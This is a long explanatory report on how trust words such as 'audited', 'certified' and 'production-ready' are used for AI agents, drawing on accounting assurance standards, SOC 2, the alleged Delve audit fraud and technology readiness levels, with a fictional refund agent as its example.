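# Graded vocabularies for trust claims about deployed AI agents

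## What is a trust claim, and what do sellers of AI agents say now?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or changing code, with limited human direction. Companies sell agents for customer service, office work and programming, and advertise them as "reviewed", "audited", "certified" or "production-ready". Each of those words is a trust claim, a public statement meant to make others rely on a product. Rules specify what evidence an accountant must have before writing "audited", or a drug company before writing "approved", but sellers of AI agents mostly work without such rules.

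The seller of an agent that answers customers' messages for online shops, looks up their orders and issues refunds through the shop's payment system might call it "audited and production-ready". "Audited" could mean that an accountant looked at how the seller stores customer data, or that the seller's engineers read through their own code. "Production-ready" could mean that the agent already runs in a thousand shops, or only that its developers think it could. A shop owner can't learn from either term whether the agent will pay people who are owed nothing or turn away people who are owed something, which is probably what the owner worries about.

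### Scope, evidence and claim ladders

The seller has left out the scope of the claim, meaning the exact version, configuration, use and period it covers. A refund agent with a $50 limit is, for the shop's purposes, a different product from the same agent with no limit. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough to establish that. Similarly, an audit of the seller's data storage covers only part of what the buyer needs to know about the agent.

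The seller has also left out the evidence, such as test results, logs or an examiner's report, that would show whether the claim is true. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) counts a claim as auditable only when it specifies four things: a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, obtainable records with named writers, and a rule for deciding the verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. Zhao requires named writers because a record's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The agent's own log of its refunds is therefore weaker evidence than the payment provider's.

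A refund claim closer to Zhao's standard might read, "In October 2026, version 4.2 issued no refund above $100 without a staff member's approval, according to the payment provider's records and the shop's approval log." One unapproved refund of $120 would make it false. The claim is narrower and less impressive than "audited", but a shop could find out if it were false.

A claim ladder is an ordered set of permitted wordings in which each stronger wording requires stronger evidence. A crude ladder for the refund agent might run from "tested by the seller" through "reviewed by an outside examiner" to "audited by an outside examiner", with written rules for the work each phrase requires. Accountants already separate reviews from audits in this way. But all the claims on a ladder must describe the same quality, and the words that sellers use for agents do not all do so.

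### Four things a trust word can express

"Production-ready" describes maturity, or how far the product has come from prototype to everyday use. "Audited" describes how strong the checking was. "Approved for" describes fitness for a stated use, and it means little unless the use is named, since an agent fit to refund unworn shoes may be unfit to settle disputed card payments. "Autonomous" describes how independent the agent is from people, which researchers grade in levels according to how much the user still decides.

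Suppose the refund agent comes in two versions. The older one has run in five hundred shops for two years, no outsider has examined it, and a staff member approves every refund. The newer one launched last week after an outside laboratory tested it for a month. It pays refunds without approval, but only for clothing and only up to $100. The older version is more mature, while the newer one has had stronger checks and acts more independently. To rank them on one scale, somebody would have to decide how many months of use equal one outside test, and a cautious bank and a small clothes shop would have good reasons to decide differently.

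Autonomy fits worst on a single scale, because more autonomy is not a reason for more trust. The less a person supervises the agent, the more a buyer should want to know about its behaviour, so the same evidence justifies less trust as autonomy increases. A single scale could still grade the strength of checking alone, if the seller had to state the maturity, intended use and autonomy separately.

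### Who checks, and who vouches

People who test and certify products have a settled vocabulary for this. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the seller. A second-party check comes from the buyer or someone else with a user's interest in the product. A third-party check comes from someone independent of the seller who has no such interest. If the seller hires a consultant to run its internal audits, the consultant's work is still a first-party check because the seller directs it.

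Checking a product and vouching for it are separate acts. Carnahan and Phelps describe a sequence in which an examiner tests, inspects or audits the product against stated requirements, someone decides whether the results show that it meets them, and only then does anyone issue a statement saying so. Repeated checks afterwards, called surveillance, keep the statement valid. ISO/IEC define an audit as the gathering and objective evaluation of information to determine *the extent to which* requirements are met. By that definition, a seller can call its product "audited" even if it did the audit itself and the product failed.

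The statement can take several forms. A self-declaration is a seller's claim with no outside check. An attestation is a report in which an independent examiner gives a conclusion on a stated subject. This sense comes from accounting; ISO/IEC use the word more broadly, for any statement that a product meets its requirements, including the seller's own. A certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard. The distinction between attestation and certification matters for agents because sellers often cite SOC 2, an accountant's attestation on a company's controls over data, alongside certificates for ISO standards. ISO does not issue certificates itself and, on its *Conformity assessment* page, sends readers to outside certification bodies. A buyer who sees an ISO badge therefore still needs to ask which body issued the certificate and what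 it covers.

### What developers had disclosed by the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed count of what agent developers publish. It first appeared in February 2026. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents and then applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It also needed some mark of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be public, usable off the shelf and general-purpose. Thirty agents passed: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business work. The refund agent would probably have been excluded because it was built for one domain, and the business platforms are the most similar products in the Index.

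Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, covering topics from price and underlying model to emergency stops and outside testing. They read public documents and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behave. A second annotator reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections; 23% replied in some form, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

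Four of the 30 agents had their own system cards, formal documents on how the developer evaluated the system and what risks it found: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23. Many developers publish evaluations of the underlying language model, but in the terms used above, these have the wrong scope. Staufer and colleagues argue that they cannot replace tests of the agent, because the behaviour that matters for safety also depends on the agent's tools, memory, planning and policies.

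Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety. Business platforms had the highest share of empty entries in these fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Yet all but five agents in the Index had at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2. Staufer and colleagues conclude that business sellers define safety mainly as compliance and data security. HubSpot's Breeze agents, one of their case studies, are typical. HubSpot reported a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) and named the firm that ran it, but published neither the method nor the results.

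All these figures count what developers have disclosed. A developer with an empty entry may have tested its agent and kept the results private. The annotators wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed an absence. The counts also depend on the annotators' judgement. In the University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (20 February 2026), the team reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The version of the paper for a conference in June gives 227 and eight for the same agents and the same cutoff date, 31 December 2025. The three headline results did not change.

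In June 2026, the AI Agent Index home page still presented the 2025 edition as current. Sellers' own product pages are the better source for what they have claimed since that edition.

### Sellers' wording in 2026

In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for putting agents to work in customer service and inside companies, and called it "battle-tested" and "proven". Its main evidence is OpenAI's own telephone support line, where Presence resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help and, within weeks, met or exceeded the benchmarks that OpenAI uses to grade human support staff. This is evidence of real use, but only on one line that the seller runs itself. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI decides that an issue is resolved, so the 75% could include calls that ended with a mistake, such as a refund paid to the wrong person. Under the heading "Proven in leading enterprises",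 the announcement names three companies, but BBVA and IAG are "exploring" uses and SoftBank is "testing" one.

Salesforce promises "trusted, autonomous AI agents" on its Agentforce product page, *Design, deploy, and orchestrate AI agents on a single platform* (as of July). It supports "trusted" with a usage figure (Agentforce handles 50% of customer service inquiries, though whose inquiries is unclear) and a first-place ranking on the software-review site G2. A buyer can infer something about the product's maturity from its popularity, but much less about how well the agents have been checked, and buyers should want more evidence of checking when the agents are also described as autonomous.

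Terms for a product's maturity can be ambiguous even when nobody is exaggerating. Anthropic's April announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, offers "production-grade agents" on a service that is in public beta, which means it is open to users but unfinished. Both descriptions can be true, because "production-grade" refers to what customers can build with features such as secure sandboxing, which confines the code an agent runs, and "beta" refers to the service that runs the agent. A shop that builds a refund agent there depends on both the agent and the beta service.

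The closest real match for the fictional agent is Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. In *The AI Agent built for enterprise scale*, Intercom writes that Fin "issues refunds instantly" and, under a heading that calls it "certified for enterprise use", lists SOC 2, HIPAA and GDPR. SOC 2 is an attestation, HIPAA is an American privacy law and GDPR is a European one, so none of the three is a certification. Elsewhere the page lists actual certifications, including ISO 27001 for information security and AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents. It also gives 99.97% uptime, an average resolution rate of 67%, and a promise to pay large customers $1 million if their resolution rate falls short of 65%. That promise offers customers more than a description would, but it again concerns resolution, and the page has no figure for how often Fin refunds the wrong amount or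 the wrong person.

AIUC-1 comes closest to evidence about behaviour. When Intercom announced its certification, it described third-party audits and quarterly adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system misbehave in more than a thousand scenarios. It concluded that its AI systems are "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". The announcement omits the test results and the version and configuration of Fin that were tested. Buyers can learn more from the compliance documents that Intercom offers through a separate online trust centre.

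How much further is uncertain, because part of the checking falls to the customer. Fin's *Trust and safety* divides responsibilities between seller and buyer, and assigns "testing and validation criteria" to the buyer. That is reasonable, since only the buyer knows its own refund policy, but it means that an audit of the seller alone can't establish whether the agent follows that policy. On its page for banks and other financial firms, Fin also says it keeps a customer "audit-ready", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for "audited". Fin uses the term because it logs every action for whoever audits that customer later.

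Richpanel, a smaller competitor, shows that a seller can state the scope of a trust claim in a few words. In *Generating text is nearly free. Production trust is not*, the company describes itself as "built for production" and cites its SOC 2 report with the words "independently audited security, confidentiality, and availability controls". A shop owner can see from this phrase that the auditor examined those three kinds of controls and not refund decisions.

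## What separates "audited" from "reviewed" in accounting?

Accountants sell several levels of work on the same financial statements, and the level determines what they may write about those statements. An accountant who has only reviewed a company's accounts can't call them audited. These levels form a working claim ladder. They all concern whether the accounts contain a serious error, but differ in how hard the accountant has looked for one.

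### Compilation, review and audit

Suppose the company behind the refund agent wants a bank loan, and its balance sheet lists $2 million that customers owe it. The bank wants to know whether the customers really owe that much.

For a compilation, an accountant arranges the managers' figures into proper financial statements and reads them for obvious mistakes, but doesn't check the $2 million. According to Caseware's *Compilation report checklist matrix required elements*, guidance from an audit-software company, the report must state that the accountant did not audit or review the figures, did not have to verify the managers' information, and offers no opinion, conclusion or assurance.

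In a review, the accountant questions the managers and carries out analytical procedures, which means looking for figures that don't fit together. If sales rose by 5% while the amount customers owed doubled, the accountant would ask why. A plausible answer that fits the other figures may be enough, and the accountant would not normally contact the customers. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 2010 that the committee behind the American rules expects reviewers to concentrate on the areas where they think errors are most likely, so they can't just work through a stock list of questions.

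An auditor also needs evidence for the figures beyond the managers' explanations. The auditor might ask a sample of customers to confirm what they owe, or check whether they paid after the year ended. The AICPA, the US professional body for certified public accountants (CPAs), adds that auditors must assess the risk of fraud and understand the company's internal controls, the routines it uses to prevent and catch mistakes.

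The table below adds a fourth service, agreed-upon procedures. The American standards it lists apply to private companies, and the AICPA listed its compilation and review sections as current in August 2025. The international standards it lists are taken from a comparison by IFAC, the global federation of accountancy bodies.

| Service | Standards (US; international) | Assurance | What the accountant may write |
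|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | AR-C 80; ISRS 4410 | None | No opinion, conclusion or assurance |
| Review | AR-C 90; ISRE 2400 | Limited | Not aware of any material changes that the statements need |
| Audit | AU-C sections; ISAs | Reasonable | In our opinion, the statements present the company's position fairly |
| Agreed-upon procedures | AT-C 215; ISRS 4400 | None | A list of the procedures and what each one found |

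With agreed-upon procedures, the client chooses the tests and the accountant reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. An accountant could compare 50 of the agent's refunds with the shop's returns records, report that 48 matched, and leave the reader to decide whether that is good enough. AI agents are new and nobody has yet settled what "good enough" means for them, so this may be the most honest service an accountant can offer.

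### Opinions and conclusions

An auditor who finds the accounts sound gives a positive opinion that they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong gives a negative conclusion, which in the international wording is that nothing has come to the accountant's attention that suggests the accounts are materially wrong. The American wording is that the accountant is not aware of any material modifications that should be made.

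A reviewer who had barely looked could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention, so the standards set a minimum amount of work. For reviews of subjects other than accounts, the AICPA's standard-setters reaffirmed in 2026 that asking questions is not enough on its own, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). They also proposed dropping the phrase "review evidence" because it could wrongly suggest that reviewers use a different kind of evidence. Reviewers use the same kind but need less of it, and under the proposal they would not have to test whether the information they receive is accurate and complete. The changes would apply to work that begins on or after 15 June 2029, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*.

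Nobody has quantified reasonable or limited assurance. The AICPA describes reasonable assurance as "high, but not absolute", and the review standards define limited assurance as a lower level that is still an acceptable basis for the accountant's conclusion. The profession ranks its services without measuring the distance between them, and a graded vocabulary for trust claims about AI agents could probably do the same.

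In accounting too, "audited" can describe accounts whatever the result of the audit. An auditor can give a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except for a stated problem), give an adverse one (they are not fair), or decline to give an opinion. Banks therefore read the opinion itself, but a customer can't do that when a seller's web page offers only the word "audited".

American rules are just as strict about work that falls short of an audit. Under *AS 3320*, a standard from PCAOB, the regulator of public companies' auditors, an accountant associated with unaudited statements must disclaim any opinion on them, and every page should be clearly marked "unaudited". With limited exceptions, the accountant should not even describe the procedures performed, presumably because a list of checks could reassure readers too much. Sellers of AI agents often do the reverse, listing safety measures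 without concluding whether they work. PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment* prescribes the title of the first section in reports on reviews of a public company's interim figures. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, accountants may express assurance only when they work to a standard that provides for it, and must make their other reports clearly distinguishable from reports that give assurance.

### Assurance on subjects other than accounts

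The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which sets the international audit rules, also wrote ISAE 3000 (Revised). This standard extends limited and reasonable assurance to almost any subject an examiner can measure, such as a company's data controls or its compliance with a contract. Under the equivalent American standards, the stronger service is an examination and the weaker one is a review. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an examination requires the same level of assurance as an audit of accounts.

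An accountant can accept such work only if it meets the preconditions in ISAE 3000, two of which matter most for AI agents. The first is suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks for judging the subject. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the report's users. Reliable criteria lead different competent examiners to similar answers. Accounting rules do this for financial statements, but nothing comparable exists for "our agent is safe". Examiners would be much more likely to agree on a claim such as "No refund above $100 without a staff member's approval".

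Before accepting the work, the accountant must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If the seller keeps no record of who approved which refund, the accountant should turn the work down. Zhao's conditions for an auditable claim, which include a stated policy and obtainable records, largely overlap with these preconditions.

Both preconditions apply to limited and reasonable assurance, so a seller can't get a vague claim assured by choosing limited assurance, the cheaper service. The accountant must also be satisfied that the work has a rational purpose. One warning sign in the standard is a client who seems likely to misuse the accountant's name.

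### SOC 2 reports

Software buyers encounter this kind of assurance mostly through SOC 2. A company describes its system and the controls that protect its customers' data, and a CPA firm examines them and gives an opinion. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, lists the areas a report can address: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the company chooses whether to add the others.

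For a shop owner worried about the agent making wrong refunds, the most relevant area is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system does its work completely, accurately and with proper authorisation. Richpanel's claim covers security, confidentiality and availability, but not processing integrity. A report that included it would be more relevant to wrong refunds, though it would still cover the seller's controls and not the merits of each refund.

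SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the controls are suitably designed at a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. For example, a company might have a rule that engineers lose access to customer data on the day they leave. A Type 1 examiner would check that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. A Type 2 examiner would also pick some engineers who had left and check when their access ended. A seller that advertises "SOC 2" without the type hasn't disclosed whether the accountant tested how the controls worked in practice.

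Members of the public usually can't read a SOC 2 report, because accountants restrict it to specified parties who know enough about the system to understand it. SOC 3, a shorter version for general readers, leaves out the detailed tests. A serious buyer can normally ask for the full SOC 2 report and should check its type, the period and areas it covers, and any failed tests.

"SOC 2 certified" is wrong because a SOC 2 report is an attestation. The examiner gives an opinion on controls that the company selected, and the company still has a report to advertise if that opinion is qualified. The Journal of Accountancy notes that even "compliance" is "a term never used in SOC 2 examinations". "Audited" is less precise than "examined" but correctly conveys the strength of the work. An accurate claim might read, "A CPA firm examined our security controls for January to June 2026 and gave an unqualified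 opinion."

Accountants' own rules do little to enforce that accuracy on software sellers' pages, because they bind accountants and not the companies they examine. The AICPA's code of conduct prohibits misleading advertising by its members, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* gives "100% pass rate" and "AICPA-approved" as examples of what the code may forbid. Advertising law is the main constraint on a seller that writes "SOC 2 certified".

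### The Delve case

In 2026, a dispute about the start-up Delve raised the possibility that hundreds of SOC 2 reports were correctly formatted but based on little or no examination. Delve, founded in 2023 and valued at $300 million within about two years, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports quickly. In late December 2025, several hundred clients received an email alleging that Delve had exposed their audit reports online and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive replied that the email was AI-generated and its claims were false. He acknowledged that a document linking to draft reports had been made public through human error, but assured clients that their reports were valid.

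A former client of Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver with help from other clients, published the full accusation in March 2026 in a newsletter post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The post alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checking. It also alleges that Delve's software offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and let them publish a web page listing impressive security measures before they had done any work.

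DeepDelver searched 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for a single sentence, about software that scans devices automatically, and found it in 493. The best-known version of this figure is that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, which is how Chio (2026) put it in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers. DeepDelver does allege that nearly everything in the reports came from one template, and shows pairs of them side by side, but the count measures only the one shared sentence. Hundreds of small companies that use the same software could innocently share a good deal of wording.

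Other findings in the post are harder to explain innocently. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports contained identical test conclusions. Each stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because "there no security incidents", with the same verb missing. Each also recorded no significant changes to key staff, which is hard to believe of 259 companies, many of them start-ups. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict while the client's description of its business was still blank. An auditor can reuse a description of a common control, but the result of a test should depend on what the auditor found. Because the files were drafts, they can't establish on their own what the auditors did before signing.

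Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Delve describes the allegedly fabricated evidence as standard templates.

The public record since then has not settled whether the reports were false. In April, The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, had quietly dropped it. The AICPA posted an undated notice that it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promised action against any members whose audits broke professional standards, and said it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators. ComplianceHub.wiki, a weaker source, lists Delve as a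 defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at the recruitment company Mercor. Chio, though highly critical, still described the allegations as unproven in late May.

Chio also writes that at least one public company reportedly advertised itself as "SOC 2 Type II audited" in its filings with the US securities regulator, based on a Delve report. If the allegations are true, investors read "audited" in an official document when no real examination had taken place.

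### Licence, independence and liability

DeepDelver's evidence includes draft reports with the expected sections, an auditor's opinion in the usual form and an accounting firm's licence number already filled in. If the accusation is right, a rule about wording would not have caught anything, because the wording was correct. Such a rule works only if the signer has something to lose by signing falsely and is free to refuse.

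Accountants can lose their licences, because state licensing boards can take enforcement action against them, as NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* describes. Most companies that sell SOC 2 software aren't CPA firms and can't give the opinion themselves, so some have built networks of accounting firms that can. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that a CPA can also be held liable for false claims a third party makes on the CPA's behalf, if the CPA has endorsed them.

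Independence is harder to protect because the software vendor often brings the auditor clients. The AICPA's ethics staff are concerned about auditors who depend on one vendor for referrals or accept its deadlines regardless of the work required. They also warn against packages in which the vendor sets the examination fee, and contracts that make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence. An auditor in such an arrangement may be independent of the company under examination, as the older rules mainly intended, but still depend too much on the vendor to risk disappointing it. Sellers of assurance in other fields face the same pressure from whoever pays them.

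Accountants also check each other's work, and firms in the AICPA's programme undergo peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026, the AICPA warned its reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal a problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that reviewers may now compare about five engagements when a firm looks risky. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm has not tailored its work to each client, the work fails to meet professional standards. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

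This would probably catch a firm that signed the same report hundreds of times, but perhaps only after two or three years. Buyers are unlikely to notice sooner because SOC 2 reports are confidential, so they rarely see two from the same auditor side by side. In the Delve case, outsiders could compare reports in bulk only after a leak. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, had complained in February, without naming a vendor, that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find only the logo changed. O'Brien's firm competes with the cheap providers and so has an interest in the complaint, but comparing reports is a good test and takes little effort.

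Most people who test AI agents work without these constraints. A laboratory generally needs no licence to call its test of a refund agent an "audit", and no state board can bar it from issuing more audits after a bad one. Copying the accountants' terms would therefore be the easy part of building a graded vocabulary for agents. Whoever builds it would also have to decide who may sign a report and what the penalty is for signing a false one.

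## What do technology readiness levels show?

The accountants' terms rank how thoroughly an examiner has looked. Engineers use a separate scale for maturity, the quality "production-ready" describes. Technology readiness levels run from 1, when researchers have published the basic principles behind a technology, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real use. Developers move a technology up the scale by testing it in conditions increasingly close to those it will face, so a level mostly reflects where the tests took place.

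The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, credits a NASA researcher with the first version of the scale, which had seven levels, in 1974. According to *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), mission managers in the 1970s wanted to use new technology from NASA's research teams, but the handover too often failed. It succeeded when the researchers had brought the technology close to flight readiness, and a shared scale let both groups discuss how close it was. John Mankins of NASA added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s.

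NASA originally required different readiness levels for different technologies. On the seven-level scale, managers could accept electronic circuits at level 5, after ground tests in simulated conditions, but propulsion systems had to reach at least level 6 and preferably level 7.

The table below gives the nine modern levels, with examples of evidence from GAO's lists for hardware and software.

| Level | What the developers have shown | Typical evidence |
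|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | Published research |
| 2 | A concept for using them | Analytic studies, small pieces of code |
| 3 | The critical function works in principle | Laboratory measurements that match predictions |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | A stand-alone prototype that solves a full-scale artificial problem |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Results from a simulation of real use, with the differences from real use explained |
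| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Tests of a nearly final design, including its data and security connections |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Measurements against the requirements in real use |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Tests of the final configuration across the expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real missions | Reports from operation |

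A relevant environment reproduces the features of real use most likely to make the technology fail, and an operational environment is real use. Developers could test the refund agent in a laboratory with invented customers. In a relevant environment, they might replay old messages from real shops and pay out test money. An operational test would need live customers and real payments.

### How an assessment works

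Under GAO's guide, assessors begin by listing the critical technologies, which are the parts that the system needs to meet its requirements and that are new or used in a new way. The other parts get no rating, so a mistake at this stage can hide a serious risk. The US Army failed to identify all the critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system, partly because it had long experience with some of them. A familiar technology can become critical again when engineers change its form or move it to a new environment.

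The programme's manager then supplies evidence such as test reports, drawings and requirements. GAO recommends a team of three to five experts, who should come from outside the programme when a major decision depends on the result. The experts check that the tests used a realistic enough version of the technology in a realistic enough environment, and were repeated enough times to be statistically significant. They can ask for more evidence or decline to assign a level. If they and the manager can't agree, the report should present both views with the evidence for each.

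When assessors group several critical technologies, they rate the group at the level of its least ready technology rather than the average, because one part that doesn't work can stop the entire system.

GAO also accepts informal assessments by a project's own staff, who use them to track progress. A rating of "Level 7" can therefore come from independent experts or from the project itself, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

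### Readiness and overruns

GAO has pressed US defence programmes to use the scale because those that start with immature technology tend to run late and over budget. Its guide compares four products. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-armour weapon began at levels 2 and 3, and its costs grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%. A Hughes satellite with solar cells at level 6 had no overruns, and neither did a Jaguar car with cruise and voice controls at level 8. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and GAO notes that changes to scope and funding also hurt the Comanche programme.

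Larger samples provide better evidence. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a study of 62 US defence programmes. Programmes whose technology was at level 7 or above when system development began had almost no delays or cost overruns. In the others, development costs grew by 32% on average, unit costs rose by 30%, and the schedule slipped by 20 months. A second study, of 37 weapon systems, found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns.

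Programmes that need new inventions are probably harder in other ways too, so these studies can't show how much of the overrun came from immaturity itself. Olechowski and colleagues also cite Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, who found no significant correlation between conducting a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or programme performance. These findings are compatible because mature technology may well help a programme, but an assessment that finds immature technology helps only if managers act on it.

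A bigger limitation for buyers of AI agents is that the studies linking readiness to success measured cost and delay, which matter most to whoever pays for development. A shop that rents a finished refund agent wants to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and has little reason to care whether its development ran 20 months late.

### Problems with the scale

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems with how engineers use the levels. They later surveyed users about which problems matter most. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most critical ones concern the complexity of whole systems. Assessors usually rate components one at a time, but failures often happen where components connect. A technology manager at BP blamed many of the big mistakes of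 an 18-year career on poor management of these connections.

This criticism applies strongly to AI agents, which consist largely of connections between a language model and other software. The model, the order database and the payment system could each work perfectly, but if the payment system reads amounts in cents and the model sends them in dollars, a customer who is owed $20 will get 20 cents.

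NASA (2023) acknowledged that its definitions of the levels had been unclear and open to different interpretations. It published a best-practice guide in 2020–21 after pressure from GAO. Héder argues that the scale lost much of its content as it spread. NASA and the US defence department developed rules for assessment and used assessors from outside the development team, but the EU adopted the levels across much of its research funding without such rules for most fields. Héder predicted confusion, and abuse by funding applicants, although in 2017 it was too early to measure either. EURAXESS, the EU's website for researchers, describes the scale as "self-declared".

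Héder's other objection is that a computer program's environment can change within a few years. Space hardly changes, so a component that has worked there will probably work there again. SHA-1, a method of producing digital fingerprints that show whether a message has been altered, was safe when it came out in the 1990s. By 2015, computing had become so cheap that about $100,000 of rented computing power was enough to defeat it, though SHA-1 itself had not changed. Héder concludes that a level for information technology means little unless it comes with an environment and a date. The same problem applies to the refund agent, because fraudsters can learn to fool it even if nobody alters it.

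### Versions for AI

AI models are also less predictable than most machines. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A system that recognises targets in clear weather, for example, might fail in fog. One successful field trial is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for a machine that fails in predictable ways.

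One adaptation of the scale, by the European Commission's AI Watch project, kept the nine levels but also considered generality, the breadth of tasks a system should handle. According to the summary in *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), the project found that only narrow applications reach high readiness. The same agent might be at level 9 for refunding unworn shoes and at level 3 for customer service in general, so a rating is meaningless unless it specifies the task.

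Another version, Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, runs from 0 to 9 and covers the path from research to monitoring after launch. Reviewers from several disciplines decide whether a project may move up, and "switchbacks" return it to an earlier level when it needs more work. Sellers update agents often, so if a scale had no way to lower ratings, an agent could keep one it earned before its latest changes.

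In August 2026, Vasquez and colleagues combined these two scales and a third into the Unified AI Readiness Level. An assessor first finds the level that the test environment supports and then looks for weaknesses in six areas: the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each area receives a cap of 9 if there is no known problem, or of 6 or 4 depending on how serious the problem is. The final level is the smallest of these numbers:

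level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

Here ℓ is the level that the tests support and c₁ to c₆ are the six caps. The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. Suppose a system has passed its final tests (ℓ = 8), but its developers don't know whether they may lawfully use its data, which caps it at 4, and nothing else is wrong. The eight numbers average 8.25, but the minimum rule gives the system a 4.

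Level 9 requires sustained operation, monitoring for changes in data and performance, and a defined process for retraining the system or acting on feedback. A system launched without monitoring can't get above level 8, however many customers it has. This condition is sensible for AI agents because their surroundings keep changing.

The scale is a flawed basis for trust claims. Vasquez and colleagues designed it to rate written descriptions, and an assessor may apply one of the six caps only when the description reveals a problem. That is reasonable for a student's thesis, whose author has little reason to hide anything, but a seller could raise its rating by deleting a sentence that reveals a problem with its data. A scheme for advertising would have to lower the level when evidence is missing.

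Vasquez and colleagues tried the scale on ten graduate theses, with a panel of AI assessors that each judged one part of the question. The theses averaged 4.5. When a single AI assessor rated the same theses on the AI Watch scale, they averaged 6.2, and six of the ten reached level 7. Nobody had established the correct levels, so the trial can't show which method is more accurate, though few theses describe anything close to a product. The trial does suggest that a rating can depend a good deal on the scale and how assessors apply it.

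The scales can disagree far more than that. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, rated AI systems for national security on five criteria: alignment (whether the system does what its commanders intend), justified confidence (whether tests give good reason to trust it), governance, data quality, and the readiness of its intended users. According to Vasquez and colleagues, systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale scored as low as 1 on the new framework's scale. The systems were hypothetical, so the cases show that a mature product could fail an assessment designed for AI, but not how often real products would.

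### Rating the refund agent

Suppose the seller of the refund agent gives it a new payment tool. The language model and the order-lookup tool have worked in hundreds of shops for two years under constant monitoring, so each would reach level 9 on its own. The seller has tried the payment tool only on old refund requests from a few clothing shops, with test money. These tests used real data in a realistic setting but did not involve real use, so the payment tool is at level 5.

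The agent can't pay refunds without the tool, so the agent is at level 5 too. The language model's success elsewhere doesn't raise that level, because under the rules of Vasquez and colleagues a system can't inherit maturity from a ready-made part. The previous version of the agent would keep its higher level, so a readiness claim has to include the version.

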